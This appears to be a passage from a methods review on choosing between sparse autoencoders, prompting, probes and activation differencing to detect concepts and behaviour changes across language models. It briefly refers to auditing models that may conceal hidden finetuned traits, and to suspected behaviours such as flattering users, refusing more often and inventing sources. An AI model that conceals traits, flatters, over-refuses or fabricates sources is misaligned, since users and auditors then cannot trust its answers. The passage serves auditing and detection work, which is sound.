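This question comes first because, as Peng and colleagues argue, SAEs are weakest when the answer is yes. In that case, the first method to try is a prompt that names the concept. Prompting was the best way to steer a model in AxBench and close to the best at detection. If there is too much text to prompt a model with, and labelled examples and activations are available, the next option is an ordinary linear probe, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from adding SAE probes. An SAE probe is worth trying alongside it if an SAE already exists for the model and real training examples are scarce, as they were in Goodfire's work for Rakuten.

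A list of suspected behaviours also counts as a set of named concepts. A developer who worries that a new model might flatter users, refuse more often or invent sources can have a judge check for each one directly, and can use discovery methods to look for behaviours that aren't on the list.

### Does the behaviour show in the model's answers?

If a behaviour doesn't appear in a model's answers, neither prompting nor an SAE applied to a separate reader model will find it there, as happened with the gender assumption in Kempf and colleagues' study. The cheapest remedy, which they also suggest, is to choose prompts that give the behaviour more chances to appear.

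If the model may be concealing something, it is worth trying to supply the start of its answer or have it write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques worked better than the SAE when Cywiński and colleagues asked their models directly, and similar ones worked well in AuditBench when an assistant model wrote many prompts.

If the weights of both the finetuned model and the original are available, the next method to try is subtracting one model's average activations from the other's. Minder and colleagues' agents identified the subject of narrow finetuning far more often this way than by questioning the model, although the signal weakened when the training data were more varied. An SAE trained on the model itself is a reasonable next step, especially when there is no earlier version to subtract. Such SAEs did well on Cywiński and colleagues' gender models but helped little in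 AuditBench.

### How many sets of text, and how many comparisons?

Kempf and colleagues' prompting pipeline is a good first choice for comparing two sets of answers. It did about as well as the SAE in their tests and needs no reader model. An outside tester needs only paid access to use it on a commercial model.

An SAE is the better method to try first when comparing one model with many others. Its lead over prompting was clearest in Jiang and colleagues' ten-model comparisons, and its encodings can be reused. This recommendation is provisional because nobody has published a test of the improved prompting pipeline on ten models.

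HypotheSAEs is the better choice for thousands of texts that each have an outcome, such as clicks or a star rating. It produced more than twice as many significant findings as pure prompting. For a few hundred texts, Carlson's method is a better fit because it uses a pretrained SAE. An SAE is also the better first choice for finding concepts that occur together, since its counts don't change when the texts are shuffled.

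### Is fine detail or overall behaviour wanted?

Kempf and colleagues recommend SAEs for details such as particular tokens and formatting, and prompting for broader changes such as tone. The right level of detail depends on who will use the finding. A programmer whose software reads a chatbot's answers needs to know that a new version writes more pipes and hyphens, because these might break the software. Someone deciding whether to release the model will learn more from being told that it gives dangerous advice.

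Some differences can be found without either method. A few lines of code can compare answer lengths or count headings, and it makes sense to run these checks before paying for sparse autoencoders or prompting.

### Does a suitable SAE exist?

An SAE is suitable if its latents cover the material under study. The public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was trained on chatbot conversations, so it is a better candidate for comparing chatbots than for studying medical records. According to Goodfire's page for the SAE, the company removed toxic latents before release but offers safety researchers access to them on request. These latents are worth requesting for any study of harmful behaviour. Their absence may explain some poor results in Jiang and colleagues' searches of the Pile. The SAE's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a search ranks the right texts) was 0.18 for angry or hostile text,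 compared with 0.46 for an embedding method, and 0.06 for sexually explicit text, compared with 0.44.

If no public SAE fits and there are thousands of texts with a known outcome, the open-source *HypotheSAEs* package can train a small SAE on the texts' embeddings, which can come from OpenAI's paid service or a free model. If there is no outcome to predict, prompting is the better choice unless a new SAE would be reused in many later projects. Training a new token-level SAE for a single comparison is rarely worthwhile.

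### Running both, and combining them

These questions can point to different methods. For example, someone who is comparing two models and cares about fine detail has a reason to choose each method. If a reader model is already running, the simplest solution is to use both. Adding the SAE to batch summaries would have increased Jiang and colleagues' token use by about 40% for LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna, and by 14% for the ten models.

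Running both methods makes the most sense when missing a difference could have serious consequences, such as before a release. Kempf and colleagues found real differences with each method that the other missed. But they warn that nobody has tested these methods enough to rely on them alone for a safety audit.

A hybrid uses one method's output inside the other. Kempf and colleagues suggest combining SAE detection with language-model summaries to capture both small details and broad behaviour, but leave this to future work. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of such a hybrid for comparing models.

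Jiang and colleagues' searches provide the best evidence that combining methods could help. Merging the SAE's ranking with an embedding method's worked better than using either alone. The two methods had different strengths. For finding prompts that contain emojis, the SAE's average precision was 0.48 and the embedding method's was 0.07. For finding requests for jokes and other humour, the SAE scored 0.44 and the embedding method 0.86.

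One hybrid for comparing models would use the SAE to select what a language model reads. The SAE would count latents across all the answers, and the counts would be used to choose, say, the 50 pairs in which the most unevenly distributed latents are active. The language model would then read those pairs in full, without the latents' labels or the marked tokens, and describe how the answers differ. This might keep the SAE's ability to count while avoiding descriptions of pipes and hyphens. A fair test would compare the hybrid with a language model that reads 50 random pairs, and with each full pipeline given the same budget.
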